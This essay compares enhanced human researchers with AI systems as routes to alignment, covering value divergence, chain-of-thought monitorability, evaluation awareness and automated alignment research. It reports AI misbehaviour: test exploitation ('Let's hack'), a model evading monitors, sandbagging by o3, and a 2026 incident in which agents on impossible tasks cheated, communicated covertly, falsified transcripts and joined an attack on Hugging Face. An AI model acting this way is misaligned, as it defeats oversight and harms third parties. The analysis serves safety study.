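Even if everyone reflects well, different people may end up with different values. Carlsmith raises this problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), starting from an argument about AI that he finds in Yudkowsky's work. Two slightly different sets of values favour much the same things in familiar situations. But someone with enormous power can search a far larger range of possible worlds for the one that ranks highest by their own values, and across that range the two sets may no longer agree at all. The best possible world by one set could then be no better than a random world by the other. This problem is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise hard for it.

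Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't limited to machines. He borrows Alexander's image of two train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then split toward opposite ends of the region. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

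Yudkowsky gives examples of small omissions that would ruin the future. If boredom is left out, people replay one perfect experience forever, and if contact with reality is left out, they live in simulations. Carlsmith says various friends of his are fine with such futures. He adds that reality corrects false beliefs, as when a bridge falls down, but doesn't correct values in the same way. Human brains are much more alike than a brain and a computer, which is kh's main point, but Carlsmith says nobody has shown that they are alike enough. He calls the idea that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

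He thinks a great many other people would do far better than an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Taken to its logical conclusion, the argument implies that you should distrust everyone but yourself, and even the person you'll be next week after reading a good book. That is a reason to doubt its premises, perhaps the one that slight differences in values are fatal or the one that somebody will optimise the whole universe.

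*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that humans might diverge radically from one another as they reflect, but that most animals, and most AI systems left to themselves, would end up much further away. The post also argues that a dictator does many of his worst deeds to stay in power, and that once his position was secure he would still have friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty much like anyone else's. One commenter objects that plenty of people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and that a purely selfish ruler might leave most of the universe unused and spend its resources on prolonging his own life.

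Another commenter suggests asking whether a person would still want something if it stopped feeling good. Parents go on looking after their children even when it's miserable, but a bully would probably stop if bullying gave no pleasure. If so, a wiser bully might find a harmless source of the same pleasure, though the commenter wouldn't rely on this with the world at stake.

Nobody can observe unlimited reflection, but moral philosophers come closest to attempting it. After careers spent on the subject, they still disagree about whether to maximise happiness, though hardly any of them defends torturing people for fun. This looks like partial convergence, which rules out some horrors but doesn't settle how anyone should use the resources of a galaxy. Philosophers also depend on other people for their salaries and reputations, which may explain some of their agreement.

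### Could a mind argue itself out of its values?

Reflection can also remove a value without replacing it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have no justification for holding some of our values, because natural selection shaped them and it doesn't track moral truth. Dale and Saad illustrate this with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you've lost your reason for holding it.

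Some versions of the argument challenge all moral values at once. Dale and Saad consider these arguably the least plausible, since it may be wiser to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes. Narrower versions challenge particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for one's own species. Accepting some of these could improve people. If someone drops a prejudice after learning where it came from, and would have agreed beforehand that she should, her values haven't drifted in the worrying sense.

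The danger is that a mind might revise its values too far. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that correctly learns to reject prejudices rooted in tribalism, then rejects the special importance of friends and family on the same grounds. A system might also seek out arguments for values it would prefer to have. Or, like Gandhi taking one pill after another, it might handle each argument acceptably and still end up with values that its developers would never have approved.

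Dale and Saad write about AI systems, but natural selection shaped the values of enhanced people more directly than those of any machine. An AI has another reason to distrust its values, since it could learn that they came from developers who are imperfectly rational and often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. People can distrust the values they learned from their parents for the same reason, as many teenagers do.

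Accepting such an argument may not change what anyone does. Philosophers have discussed these arguments intensively for about twenty years, and the ones who find them convincing still seem to love their children. If Byrnes is right about inborn social drives, that is because knowing why a child's smile is rewarding doesn't stop it from being rewarding. Enhanced people would keep this protection as long as their drives stayed intact. A language model whose kindness belongs to a character it learned from text might have less of this protection. But a much more intelligent person might be less willing to accept the argument and keep acting as before, and one with access to adult gene editing could try to change the drives themselves.

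For AI systems, Dale and Saad recommend erring towards too little change, because responding correctly to a debunking argument won't make a dangerous system safe, but responding wrongly could make almost any powerful safe system dangerous. They propose giving power to a group of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. They hope that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead the others. They admit that this suits only situations where doing nothing for a while is safe. The same precaution would suit a team of enhanced researchers, which is a reason to recruit people who disagree about ethics rather than ten clones of the same person.

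### One or two steps beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of these worries about vastly intelligent minds, because they propose enhancing researchers only to a level slightly beyond Einstein or von Neumann.

Limited power removes much of the worry about divergence, because extremal Goodhart applies to someone who can remake the universe, and a brilliant employee can't. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, under the heading *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one participant pointed out that if everyone with different values were a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Another replied that people's concerns overlap a great deal in ordinary life. Almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care about each other to some extent.

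Einstein and von Neumann are mildly reassuring examples, since both had recognisably human motives. They also show that great intelligence does not guarantee agreement. In the early years of the Cold War, von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, while Einstein campaigned for disarmament. They may have differed more about what the Soviet government would do than about what they valued, but a team that included both would still have had to resolve the disagreement.

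Small steps could still add up to a large change. If researchers one step beyond Einstein fell just short of solving alignment, they would have a strong reason to want another step, and would probably be better than anyone else at arguing for it. "One or two steps" is a limit only if someone sets it beforehand and people outside the team enforce it, comparing each researcher with who she was before any treatment.

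The improvements Yudkowsky and Soares hope for might help people keep their values. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they expect enhanced researchers to notice when they are rationalising and to stop being systematically overconfident. Such researchers could better predict how further treatment would affect them, although the first people treated would lack this advantage. The same honesty could also make them more vulnerable to debunking arguments, because a person who never rationalises has fewer ways to keep a loyalty she can't justify. Philosophy journals already contain such arguments, so superhuman intelligence isn't needed to produce them.

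The harder questions come back when the team designs its superintelligence, which could remake a great deal. If it is to be a sovereign, the researchers have to decide whose values it should have. CEV would leave that decision to humanity's extrapolated wishes, but if Carlsmith's doubts are justified, those wishes might overlap on little more than not being turned into paperclips. The researchers could put off the decision if the system kept accepting correction, but they would still have to decide who gets to correct it.

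## Which kind of mind is easier to inspect, test and correct?

Nobody can guarantee that a mind will start with good values or keep them, so it matters a lot whether other people can find and repair a fault. Millidge bases his case for AI systems on this point. He lists six ways in which developers have more access to an AI, or more control over it, than anyone has with a human.

| | AI system | Human |
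|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Developers wrote it | Mostly unknown |
| Thoughts | Software can record them unnoticed | Scanners are crude and conspicuous |
| Experience | Developers choose the training data | People go and find things out |
| Time | Operators can pause, restore and branch it | Nobody can rewind a brain |
| Edits | Training can adjust any weight | Drugs and electrodes are blunt tools |
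| Copies | Exact and cheap | Even clones differ |

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made much the same case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They called AI systems white boxes and human brains black boxes. They argued that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and that most children still turn out reasonably well.

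In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replied that he was sick of arguing about whether AI systems are "white boxes" or "black boxes", and offered two statements that he hoped everyone could accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can see all its weights and internal activity and can adjust the weights by gradient descent (a step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss), which nobody can do even to a mouse. The second is that a satisfying explanation of why the model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aircraft designer could probably explain quite quickly why a plane pitches left in thin air. Much of the disagreement over Millidge's list is about which of these two facts matters more.

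### Knowing how the mind learns

Developers know an AI's reward function, its training data and the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Millidge expects that by the time developers build AGI, they will also have some idea where in the system to look for its values. Neuroscientists don't know what learning algorithms the brain uses or how it represents rewards.

A laboratory that enhanced people only by changing their genomes would also need to know in fine detail how genetic differences affect character. Millidge thinks working this out is at least as hard as predicting what a network will learn from its data, and far slower. Developers can train many networks on different data and compare them. Geneticists mostly have to study the variation that already exists, because creating children to see how they turn out would raise grave ethical problems, and each experiment would take about twenty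 years.

However, developers can know how a model was trained without knowing what the training produced. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares wrote that there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. The experiments on emergent misalignment illustrate this, since the researchers chose every training example and the model still became malicious in ways that none of the examples contained. But the follow-up work supports Millidge, because within the year another team had found internal features that controlled the misbehaviour, which is faster than anyone could investigate a sudden change in a person's character.

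Parents, however, have raised decent children without knowing any of this. Byrnes gives most of the credit to evolution. He thinks that saying parents sculpt children into kind adults is nearly as absurd as saying they sculpt them into adults with four-chambered hearts, although parents can certainly do damage through starvation, isolation or lead dust. He guesses that the inborn drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode to describe, and says nobody knows what those lines are. This ignorance does little harm as long as enhancement leaves the drives alone, but if enhancement disturbed them, nobody would know how to restore them.

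### Reading thoughts

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes while working on a problem. Software can scan this text for signs of bad intentions without interrupting the model, which Millidge calls the easy mode of monitoring. He thinks people could decode the reasoning of future models even if it took the form of strings of numbers, because the numbers must carry information from one step to the next. Researchers could train simple detectors on the numbers, or feed them to a copy of the model and ask it to explain them. Brain scanners can sometimes recover a simple decision, an image or a few words, but this is far too little to expose a conspiracy, and people know when they are being scanned.

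*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text a model writes while reasoning is worth reading. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which processes each word through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. If a model has 100 layers and each step of an argument takes at least one of them, an argument of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the text several times. Because models first learn from human writing, they normally write this text in ordinary language, which people can follow.

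A model could solve easier problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring it on those problems relies on its habit of thinking aloud. This habit has been surprisingly useful. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack". But a model could lose the habit more easily than it could stop writing out reasoning it needs, and even on hard problems the incriminating part of the reasoning may be short enough to leave out. Some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. An AI that a bank trusts to approve payments could do plenty of damage by wrongly answering "yes".

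Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the opportunity fragile and described several ways of losing it:

- Much heavier reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, could let the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers might train the chain of thought itself to look tidy or harmless, after which it would be a poorer guide to how the model reached its decision.
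- Training the final answers to please people could have a similar effect, because some of the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning.
- New designs might let a model do long reasoning internally, with no need to write anything.

To detect such losses, developers need to measure how readable the reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade the text on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades are easy to produce, but a high grade wouldn't prove that the model reached its answer in the way it described.

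Within about a year, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, released with Astra on 3 September 2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was encoding its reasoning, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as the account by Korbak and colleagues would predict. The model's safety card, quoted by Gizmodo, is blunter and describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Gizmodo also points out that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was an author of the 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring fragile.

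Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. This lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the prospect of other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Millidge's second advantage therefore depends partly on company policy, and a company can give it up to get a faster or cleverer model.

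OpenAI reports that Astra is nonetheless better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. That result alone could mean either that Astra misbehaves less or that it reveals less. OpenAI also tested what Astra does when it browses the web or operates a workplace computer, and found fewer unauthorised transactions and other destructive actions. That makes better behaviour the more likely explanation, but as the reasoning gets harder to read, developers have to rely more on tests of what models do.

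Even Astra's reasoning is far easier to inspect than a person's. The danger is that developers will rely too much on inspecting it. People can keep things to themselves, so companies have auditors and require two signatures on a large cheque. A developer who sees a clean chain of thought could conclude that such precautions are unnecessary.

### Controlling what a mind experiences

Millidge admits that developers can't easily check all of the huge body of text a model first learns from. But later training increasingly uses material and tasks that developers make themselves, and they can keep an AI in a simulated world for as long as they like. Schools have much less control over what a child learns, since she can talk to her friends and read whatever she finds.

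Choosing what a mind sees doesn't determine what it will conclude. Byrnes points out that he can lie in bed, stare into space and work out something new about string theory. A powerful AI that could do the same would be hard to steer through its inputs alone. Soares imagines developers using a record of many of von Neumann's thoughts to train an AI to think as he did. Like von Neumann in its place, the AI might notice that it isn't human, work out who is using it and for what, and ask whether it shares their aims. It could come to doubt its developers even though its training data contained only human thoughts.

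A simulation also has to be convincing to work as a test. Korbak and colleagues note that models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and that this can affect how they behave. Suppose a model misbehaves at one real opportunity in ten, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of tests. Testers would then see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. They could correct for this if they knew how often it recognised a test, and one way to find out is to look for remarks about tests in its chain of thought. Test results are therefore also harder to interpret when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

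People also behave better at job interviews than afterwards, so knowing someone for years gives better evidence of how they usually behave. Developers can get similar evidence by monitoring an AI in actual use, as OpenAI says it now does whenever outside customers have Astra use software tools. This shows how the AI behaves outside tests, but any harm it does is real.

An OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 showed how incomplete a developer's control of an AI's surroundings can be. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software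 tools. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation from the others and break into a piece of test software by exploiting a specified weakness. The test's creators had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose was to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had set the tasks, the software environment and the scoring, but had not managed to control which other agents each agent came into contact with. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI has said that agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

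Better engineering can close leaks like these, and OpenAI says it has since made its isolation stricter. But developers could have "complete control" only if they made no mistakes, and as these systems become more capable, a small mistake is likely to have larger consequences.

### Pausing and starting again

An operator can stop an AI at any time, return it to a saved version, or start several copies from the same point and train each one differently. The nearest human equivalent Millidge can think of is freezing the whole person. Belrose and Pope valued resets mainly for research. Unlike human volunteers, who remember earlier sessions, an AI whose memory is wiped after each trial can't adapt to its testers. Other researchers can also repeat the experiment exactly.

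Byrnes accepts this for today's language models, whose weights stay the same while they work. But a brain-like AI would keep learning. Even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the system that passed the tests, so the results might no longer apply. Developers could let copies learn under many different conditions and see how far they change. That would be reassuring about the next few weeks of learning, but less so about ten years of use.

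Retraining until a fault disappears is also risky because, as Millidge mentions in passing, the model may have fooled the developers' detector instead of losing the fault. Suppose that 80 of every 100 models a company trains have a dangerous fault, and that its detector catches 90% of the faulty ones and never rejects a good one. Then 8 faulty models and 20 good ones pass, so if the company retrains until a model passes, the chance that it ends up with a faulty one is about 29%, compared with 80% without the detector. But if the detector catches only half of the faulty models, 40 of them pass along with the 20 good ones, and the chance is about 67%. Further attempts don't improve these odds, because the company stops at the first model that passes, so only a better detector or a better training method would help.

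No one can restore the outside world from a saved version. OpenAI could stop every agent that took part in July, but that couldn't undo a break-in at another company.

Colleagues can suspend an enhanced researcher from a project, but they can't restore her to an earlier state. People change slowly, which partly makes up for this. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, kh argues that slower development allows more human thought about each step, and that a government working at human speed could legislate as the development happened. An AI company would have to pause deliberately to get the same benefit, and its competitors might not wait.

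### Changing a mind directly

If a model misbehaves, developers can train it until it stops, and each adjustment reaches every part of the network. They can sometimes find and weaken an unwanted concept inside it, or trace a behaviour to particular groups of weights. Millidge thinks the closest equivalent for a person would be artificially stimulating the brain's reward system, which he expects to be less precise.

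Soares objected that having a network's weights isn't the same as understanding them. Pope replied in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that "white box" had almost nothing to do with understanding. He meant that adjusting a network directly controls it better than rewarding and punishing it from outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the network works. The quick repair of the insecure-code model is good evidence for this claim, since it didn't require anyone to know why the model had gone wrong.

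The malicious replies in that case were visible, but Belrose and Pope also claimed that training would tend to remove faults nobody had seen. They argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would dismantle the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something more useful. Byrnes answers that people can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. He guesses that brains revise desires by a much cruder procedure than gradient descent, in which case the argument might hold for language models and fail for brain-like AI. Even for language models, the argument is strongest for an elaborate plot that takes up a lot of the network. A disposition to behave well until a good opportunity arises would need very little circuitry, so training would gain little by removing it.

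Editing can also make monitoring less reliable. If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, it may stop cheating, or it may cheat without mentioning it, and the developers will have lost their best way of telling which. Parents who punish every confession run the same risk. Developers can keep some detectors out of training altogether, but Korbak and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough. If a team repeatedly reads chains of thought to find loopholes in its training tasks, closes them and trains again, it may end up favouring models whose reasoning reveals less. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training on the reasoning, because some of it might make models much safer. A developer would have to weigh that improvement against the loss of visibility.

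Anyone who has the weights can also make a good model worse, as the insecure-code experiments did. An enhanced researcher's brain is hard to access, which makes her hard to correct but also protects her from anyone who wants to make her less scrupulous.

### One mind in many places

Once developers have aligned one set of weights, they can run identical copies wherever they need them. Enhanced humans would all be different, so society would have to align each one separately. Cloning would reduce the variety, but Millidge suspects that chance events in development would still make clones differ from one another.

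Suppose that any new mind has a 1% chance of being dangerous. A thousand enhanced people would almost certainly include some dangerous ones, probably around ten, which is a situation ordinary societies cope with every day. With a thousand copies of one AI, there would be a 99% chance that none were dangerous and a 1% chance that all were. The expected number of dangerous minds is ten in both cases, so which is preferable depends on how much damage ten could do among 990 decent colleagues, compared with a thousand who have no decent colleagues.

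One commenter on kh's note trusted enhanced people to deal with the psychopaths among them, but didn't extend this trust to AI systems because AI systems are so easy to change and copy. One careless project could produce a dangerous AI and spoil things for all the careful ones.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what such a group can do. Agents working on the same task found one another and formed teams of what they called "exact duplicates". Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. Others recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside what they had been asked to do, and took part anyway. Anyone recruiting 700 people for such an attack would have risked one of them going to the police, because people's consciences differ.

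But shared weights can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 used the message board, so copies of the same model behaved very differently depending on their task and what they came across. Organisation also mattered, since one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. The investigators say the estimates rest partly on automated analysis of a very large record.

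Mixing different models might restore some of the variety that protects human groups, and it fits Dale and Saad's advice to give power only to AI systems with very different outlooks. The July attack suggests that the differences would have to be large. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, although Redwood Research estimates that it accounted for only roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the activity presumably came from the other main model, an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Two models from one company may have learned from much the same data and tasks, so they could easily share a weakness.

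Copying an AI model spreads its faults but also makes them easier to repair. Once developers find out what went wrong and retrain the model, they can replace every copy. A flaw in the upbringing of a thousand enhanced people would have to be corrected in each person separately, and many of them might not agree that anything was wrong with them.

### Knowing when something is wrong

These tools for correcting an AI are useful only if somebody can tell that it needs correcting. This is the main objection to Millidge's argument, and the July investigation shows why more access doesn't fully answer it. Wijk and colleagues had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's chain of thought. It would be hard to name a human conspiracy that left such a full record. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they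 describe as often unreliable. They found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and some of the activity under investigation was missing from the data. The record was invaluable for working out what had happened, but it hadn't prevented the attack, which went on for more than a day.

People have much less access to each other's minds than to an AI's internals, but they have far more practice at understanding each other. kh points out that we have long experience of humans and of how to raise them. Voters, politicians and researchers would start with better intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a large number of AI systems. If an enhanced colleague becomes secretive, or begins to talk as though the rules don't apply to her, her coworkers have seen this before and know roughly where it leads. They can also ask themselves what would make them behave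 that way. Putting oneself in an AI's place can mislead, because a person's apology usually has something to do with regret, while a model may produce the same words for reasons that have no human counterpart.

Familiarity with human minds often doesn't help people detect the deceivers who matter most here. Fraudsters and charming psychopaths sometimes fool people for decades, and sometimes fool their own families. Knowledge of ordinary people would also apply less as enhancement went further. Colleagues could probably still read someone somewhat more intelligent than Einstein, since people worked with Einstein without much difficulty. But nobody knows what ambition or contempt would look like in a person with an IQ of 300, or whether that person would ever show it.

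Soares has a more general reason to doubt that tests can settle the question for AI. If someone trained squirrels to reproduce and they did it well, that would be no evidence of whether much cleverer squirrels would invent birth control. Similarly, an AI's good behavior while it has no real chance of overpowering people is little evidence of what it would do if it had that chance. A theory of its cognition might help people predict this, but first theories tend to fail in new conditions. Even Newton's mechanics, after many successes, turned out to be wrong at very high energies. Physicists could revise it, but Soares thinks people wouldn't survive a comparable mistake about a superintelligence. This argument also counts against vastly enhanced humans, but much less against a modest improvement on people we already know.

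He also worries that researchers who learn to understand a network will probably see how to make it more capable before they see how to align it, so inspection could lead to the dangerous system sooner. Byrnes adds that even an easy technical solution might go unused, because some developers would be careless or would want an AI that pursued a goal as hard as possible.

AI developers can test their detectors, an advantage in diagnosis that Millidge's list leaves out. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring how well monitors catch misbehaving agents in controlled settings while a separate team tries to defeat the monitors. Developers could also deliberately train a fault into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. If the auditors found 45 out of 50 such faults, their miss rate for faults of that kind would be about 10%. The rate could be much higher for a fault that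 arose by itself in a more capable model and that nobody had thought to plant. Even a limited estimate like this isn't available for human judgement of character, because nobody can create 50 people with secret vices and count how many an interview panel or a lifelong friend would miss.

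## If enhanced researchers can be trusted with alignment, can AI researchers?

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve the alignment problem, while AI companies hope to hand much of the same work to AI systems. Both plans depend on minds more capable than today's researchers, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other has to explain the difference.

### Pressman's argument and the post it answers

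In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares recommended that humanity stop developing AI and look for other routes to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. He admitted that uploading is dangerous too, but expected its dangers to be easier to overcome. John David Pressman, who posts as jdp, answered with the parity argument, which runs roughly as follows.

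1. Nobody can check a large neural network by taking it apart and reasoning about the pieces.
2. For that reason, people can't trust such a network nearly as far as they would have to trust a superintelligence.
3. Nobody can check an enhanced or uploaded human in this way either.
4. Therefore people can't trust enhanced or uploaded humans of comparable intelligence.

Step 2 is a view that Pressman attributes to Soares but rejects himself. The argument would succeed if opacity were Soares's only reason for distrusting AI, but he also expects training to produce minds that care about strange by-products of whatever their developers rewarded. He can therefore trust an equally opaque person who got her values in the ordinary human way.

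A different part of Soares's post helps Pressman, though. Soares uses a human example to explain why laboratory tests can't show what an AI would do with real power. Before making Bob dictator of your country, you might make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the position. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, and he has never had very different options, such as ordering the army to intimidate parliament. The problem is the same for Bob with an IQ of 300, or for an uploaded Bob running at a thousand times normal speed.

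Pressman thinks people can learn to trust complicated systems by building and testing them. His example is the Wright brothers, who came to doubt the published data on wings, built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred designs. They had made over a thousand glides by the end of 1902, and they solved steering before they added an engine. He bases his confidence in neural networks partly on the finding that when researchers remove part of a trained network, later parts correct the error without retraining.

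That is good evidence about a network's abilities but weaker evidence about its values. Pressman himself acknowledges that the world corrects a mind that misunderstands physics but may not correct one that misunderstands what people want. Also, a glider crash hurts one pilot, whereas Soares is worried about a first flight with everyone on board.

### The argument in reverse

Yudkowsky has since urged humanity to stop and augment people, and not to stop and look for a clever theory. One commenter, who agreed with Pressman, turned the parity argument round:

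1. People can become much more intelligent and keep their good intentions, although nobody can analyse a brain piece by piece.
2. If that is possible for one kind of opaque mind, it is probably possible for another.
3. Developers have more control over an AI than anyone has over a person.
4. Therefore developers could probably align a very capable AI without waiting for enhanced humans, and pessimists overestimate the difficulty.

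The same commenter called augmentation a worse version of OpenAI and Anthropic's existing plan to leave much of the alignment problem to a more intelligent mind. Society would also accept far stricter control of AI researchers than of human ones, and companies have stronger incentives to impose it.

Someone else replied that the two plans have to solve different problems. Enhancement starts with people who presumably mean well, so the problem is making them more intelligent, which is a matter of biology. An AI researcher would presumably be intelligent enough already, and getting it to mean well is a problem in computer science.

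This reply is right that the reverse argument has a gap. According to Premise 1, a mind can keep good intentions as it grows more intelligent, but that is no reason to think an AI has good intentions in the first place. At most, someone who believes enhancement can be safe should be more hopeful about scaling up an AI that is already well-intentioned, so the reverse argument depends heavily on whether any AI is.

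### Good outputs and good intentions

Another participant in that discussion described today's language models as aligned in outcome but not in intent. On the pessimistic view, their good outputs come from something unrelated to being nice, closer to a drive to produce certain odd patterns of text, which would become dangerous in a much more capable system. Humans are at least somewhat aligned in intent, and should stay that way unless someone radically rearranges their brains. This is the "pre-aligned" claim again, and it is the main reason for treating enhanced human researchers and AI researchers differently.

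Pressman had heard the objection before and mocked it as "It understands but it doesn't care!" He points to constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a model's judgements based on those principles guide the training. He argues that models must grasp what an abstract word such as "freedom" means, because training can produce the intended behaviour from it. He thinks critics start from a reasonable worry, that networks may generalise in unexpected ways, but end up believing that a little schemer is hidden inside the model. Another commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* asked what evidence there was that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, and what it would mean for that claim to be true.

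These are fair questions, but one of Pressman's own examples shows why the distinction matters. The usual remedy for a model that is learning to write only "yes" is to stop training before the text becomes absurd, so that the output looks normal. Pressman considers this the worst of the four remedies he discusses, because the faulty reward has been shaping the model's behaviour all along. A model can therefore look fine while moving toward behaviour its developers would hate.

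One reply to Pressman's supporters holds that watching a system's outputs will never be enough to tell whether it can be trusted, and that people must either understand the system deeply or see what it does with power. Humans pass the second test to some extent, since every parent has had nearly complete power over a baby and most babies do well, but no AI has a comparable record.

However, the record of human behavior covers only moderate amounts of power. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes a "god emperor test" of whether a mind would leave democratic institutions in charge if it could do whatever it liked. The reply concedes that most humans would fail. Its writer had a seemingly kind college friend who said he would, given the option, kill everyone alive and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure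 as possible.

Behavioural tests help if a pretender would sometimes act differently in them from a well-meaning mind. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to mean well or to be pretending, and each test independently has a 5% chance of exposing a pretender. A hundred clean tests would reduce the probability of pretence from 50% to about 0.6%. But if there is a 30% chance that a pretender could recognise and pass every test, the same results would leave the probability at about 23%, and a thousand more clean tests would barely change it. To reduce it further, testers need a different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal activity.

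The same arithmetic applies to an enhanced researcher who might be hiding her intentions, but her colleagues would start with better odds that she is sincere, because most people aren't pretending to be decent and she would have an ordinary human mind with some changes. People disagree about what the starting odds are for AI.

Evidence from tests is mixed. In the comments on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a researcher who had tested OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, reported that it sometimes deliberately did badly on a test, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. Training made such behaviour rarer but didn't eliminate it. The post's writer replied that the behaviour was rare to begin with, and that models which scheme only occasionally tend to report one another. A high rate would show that something was wrong, but the researcher warned that even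 a rate of zero wouldn't prove that the problem was solved.

### Who would check the work?

In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith treats enhanced humans as an alternative if people can't build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely take over the research. Building one probably requires some success in giving AI human-like values. Enhanced humans might have such values by default and also be better at the research than anyone alive. But he adds that anyone who thinks even an alignment MVP would fail to solve the problem needs to explain why enhanced humans would succeed.

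In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. Knowing how to transmute lead should feel different from merely thinking you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein could, and that they might eventually succeed whenever they expect to. Einstein worked out general relativity from faint clues, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious.

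They think AI can't fill this role for two reasons. Developers have no supply of known correct answers about how to align a superintelligence, so they can't train a system specifically to produce such answers. And if the system proposed a solution anyway, developers couldn't check whether it was safe.

The first reason doesn't apply to enhanced researchers, who would get their ability from general intelligence and their motives from being human, but the second does. If ten enhanced researchers announce that they have solved alignment, everyone else has to take their word for it or find a way to check. Outsiders could at least test how well the researchers know their own limits by having them predict the results of thousands of experiments in other fields and state how confident they are. Good calibration would be encouraging, though alignment might be unlike those fields.

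In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine the checking problem for AI. They sketch a plan in which AI agents and people together study how to align the next, more capable agent. At each stage the team produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the agent joins the team and helps to assess its own successor. People set the goals at first, but later they act more like a funding body, reading the agents' reports and deciding what to pay for.

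Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AI agents to do alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent schemes. Some of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which human judges tend to get wrong. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one.

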